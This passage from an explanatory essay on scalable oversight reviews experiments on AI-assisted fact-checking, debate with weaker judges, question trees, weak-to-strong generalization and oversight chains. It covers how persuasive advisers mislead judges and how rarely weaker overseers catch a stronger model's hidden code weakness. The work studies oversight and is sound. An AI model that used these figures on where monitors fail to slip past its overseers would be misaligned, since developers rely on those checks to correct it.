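Jain and colleagues tested a practical version on a task where the AI was already the better judge. People and an AI checker rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. The checker divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations and gives a verdict. Its designers took these steps from existing fact-checking systems, though they resemble factored cognition. The researchers measured the checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and checking how often the usable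 results agreed.

The checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 percent or lower, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the checker 60.5 percent. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

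to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff after seeing these data, so it may work less well on other sentences.

They then showed people parts of the checker's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing its reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the verdict was right but less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Showing search results and quotations while hiding the verdict worked better. When the hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not make them less accurate.

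When people with this evidence judged the difficult sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. Some of the increase may be due to practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people without any help brought overall accuracy to 90.3 percent. The quotations made no measurable difference in that round, and people who saw the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than people without help.

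These results support a limited form of amplification, in which a person and a model do better together than either does alone. They also show that an assistant's usefulness depends on who is using it. Both the models and the people would change over a series of training rounds, so developers would have to keep testing whether the assistance still helped.

### Debate with weaker judges

Researchers have tested debate more often than the other early proposals, but in many of the tests the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories in this way. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after reading a debate and 60 percent of the time without one. For comparison, the researchers also tested a single adviser who argued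 for an assigned answer, right or wrong. More capable advisers persuaded judges more often and so made them less accurate.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using weaker language models as judges instead of people. Debate did better than a single adviser with an assigned answer on every kind of task. But when the judge could already see all the material, debate did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

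An adviser with an assigned answer is a weak baseline for debate, since it is wrong half the time by design. In practice, people would ask a model for the answer it considers best. Kenton and colleagues also tested debate against this kind of adviser and found no consistent overall advantage. Debate did help judges when the model they were overseeing was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same with people who read arguments for both answers.

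Jain and colleagues included a simple debate in their fact-checking study, with one AI argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". Judges with the debate were right on 64.9 percent of the difficult sentences, compared with 67.3 percent without help, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The debate didn't mislead them when the checker was wrong or help them when it was right. The study did not test debate at its best, because the debate was long and the model had no training in arguing both sides.

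Debate may have worked well when stories were hidden from judges partly because it gave them quotations they could not otherwise see. That would fit the fact-checking results, where evidence helped more than argument. This is a problem for the early proposals, whose hardest cases are those where the judge has the evidence but cannot work out what it means.

Most of these studies only instructed existing models to debate, so training could change the results. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates and found that their judges became more accurate. They also found that a much simpler method, showing the judge a separate argument for each answer with no rebuttals, was a strong competitor. Prover-estimator debate, meant to handle obfuscated arguments, is still mainly a theoretical result.

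### Trees of small decisions

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) credit the 2018 amplification experiments and OpenAI's book summaries for the idea of building up weak human feedback over many small decisions. Their tool helps people who can't program to specify a website before an AI system builds it.

A user might start with "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The tool divides the project into a tree of topics, such as what the site does and how it looks, and asks simple questions about each. The user chooses or ranks options, or says she doesn't care or doesn't know. After each topic, the tool summarizes her preferences and revises the remaining questions. When it has finished the tree, it writes a specification.

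Zhou and colleagues tested the tool on 37 specifications based on real websites. A language model played the user, and another judged what share of the user's requirements appeared in the result.

| Model that wrote the specification | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

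Zhou and colleagues report that the tree improved Gemini's result by 54 percent relative to ordinary conversation. But ordinary conversation made Gemini's specification worse than asking no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the tree improved Gemini's result by 19 percent and Claude's by only about 4 percent.

The tool addresses a different problem from the one amplification was meant to solve. The simulated user already has a complete list of what she wants, and the tool helps find out what is on it. She never has to judge a plan she doesn't understand. Getting the request right may matter more for many uses of AI, but it doesn't help people choose the infrastructure bill when nobody knows which version would work.

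Yin and colleagues divide the work differently, by giving each question to a randomly chosen specialist. A cardiologist may be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and the specialists rule out one wrong answer at random. If an AI system avoids the ruled-out answer with frequency *q*, its accuracy is

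3*q* − 2

A system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90 percent of the time is therefore right about 70 percent of the time. Random guessing avoids it 75 percent of the time, which the formula correctly converts to 25 percent accuracy. When a system is 70 percent accurate, researchers need almost four times as many of these judgments as full answers to estimate its accuracy equally precisely.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles iterated amplification, but explain that it does not divide the task itself, so every specialist sees the whole question. They derived the specialists' judgments from known answers instead of asking doctors, so their experiments did not test how often real specialists wrongly exclude something.

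### Have the full proposals been tried?

Jain and colleagues list iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among the methods that researchers have proposed "but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". The book-summary project is a counterexample, because summarizing a novel is a realistic task. Bowman and colleagues count the project among the few early experiments on scalable oversight.

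However, it tested only part of each proposal, because no overseer had to choose the subquestions and no assistant helped people check a summary against the book itself.

The statement by Jain and colleagues is therefore fair if it refers to the whole procedure, in which a person uses AI assistants to judge difficult work, a new model learns from those judgments, and that model then assists with something harder. It is too strong if it means that nobody has tried any version on real work, because CriticGPT covered the first part. Nobody has published the rest, though a laboratory may have done it privately.

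### Relying on generalization

OpenAI's Superalignment team also studied what happens if the overseer doesn't get stronger. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, including Leike and Sutskever, trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one. The weak model stood in for a human supervisor, and its labels contained many mistakes. The strong model might learn to repeat those mistakes, or it might work out the intended task and do it better than the weak model.

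The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed. If the weak model scores *w*, the strong model trained on correct labels scores *c*, and the strong model trained on weak labels scores *s*, the share is

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If a weak teacher scores 60, and a strong model scores 90 when trained on correct labels but 78 when trained on the teacher's labels, the strong model has recovered 60 percent of the gap. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers also trained it to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the teacher's labels.

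The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where ordinary training recovered only a small part of the gap. Reward models make this prediction, so the method was weakest in the part of training that RLHF and recursive reward modeling depend on most.

The experiment is directly relevant to ELK because a strong model that copies its teacher's mistakes is like the human simulator, and one that does the task correctly is like the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues had ruled out simple training by theoretical argument. Burns and colleagues measured how often something similar succeeds on real networks, and found that the success rate varied greatly from task to task.

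They also gave reasons the real problem could be harder. Future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make those mistakes easier to copy than GPT-2's. And GPT-4 had already been trained on many examples of people doing the tasks correctly, while such examples may not exist for superhuman work.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested a variation drawn from the older proposals. The weak model taught a slightly stronger model, which taught the next, and so on, instead of teaching the strongest one directly. This helped with chess puzzles but did little for the other tasks. The method kept the successive rounds of training from the older proposals, but each new model learned from a teacher less capable than itself. Christiano had required every overseer to be more capable than the system it trains.

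### From a guarantee to a probability

None of the methods now in use comes with an argument that alignment will pass from each system to the next. Constitutional AI does not require a grader more capable than the system in training, and weak-to-strong generalization deliberately uses a weaker one. The experiments with human judges measure accuracy on one set of questions with one model, so a good result does not show that the method would work on that model's successor.

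In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how far the induction holds if each step can fail. In their chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to beat a stronger opponent. One was debate, and in another the overseer had to find a weakness the opponent had hidden in a computer program.

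Engels and colleagues gave models ratings like those of chess players and estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. A developer can cover a large gap in many small steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, but every step has to work. The researchers therefore looked for the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success.

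For a final system rated 400 points above the first overseer, a difference that would let a chess player score about 91 percent against a weaker opponent, the best chances were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden weakness in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The chances were even lower for larger gaps. These figures depend on the rules of each game, and changing the rules could make the overseer's job much easier or harder. The games also did not include training, so they don't measure whether a system that passes inspection has the right goals. But they put the induction in a form that experiments can test, and they include a failure rate at each step, which Christiano's argument assumed to be zero.

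DeepMind's plan treats training with amplified oversight, which uses the kind of assistance that Christiano proposed, as a first line of defense. It adds further safeguards in case the trained system is misaligned anyway.
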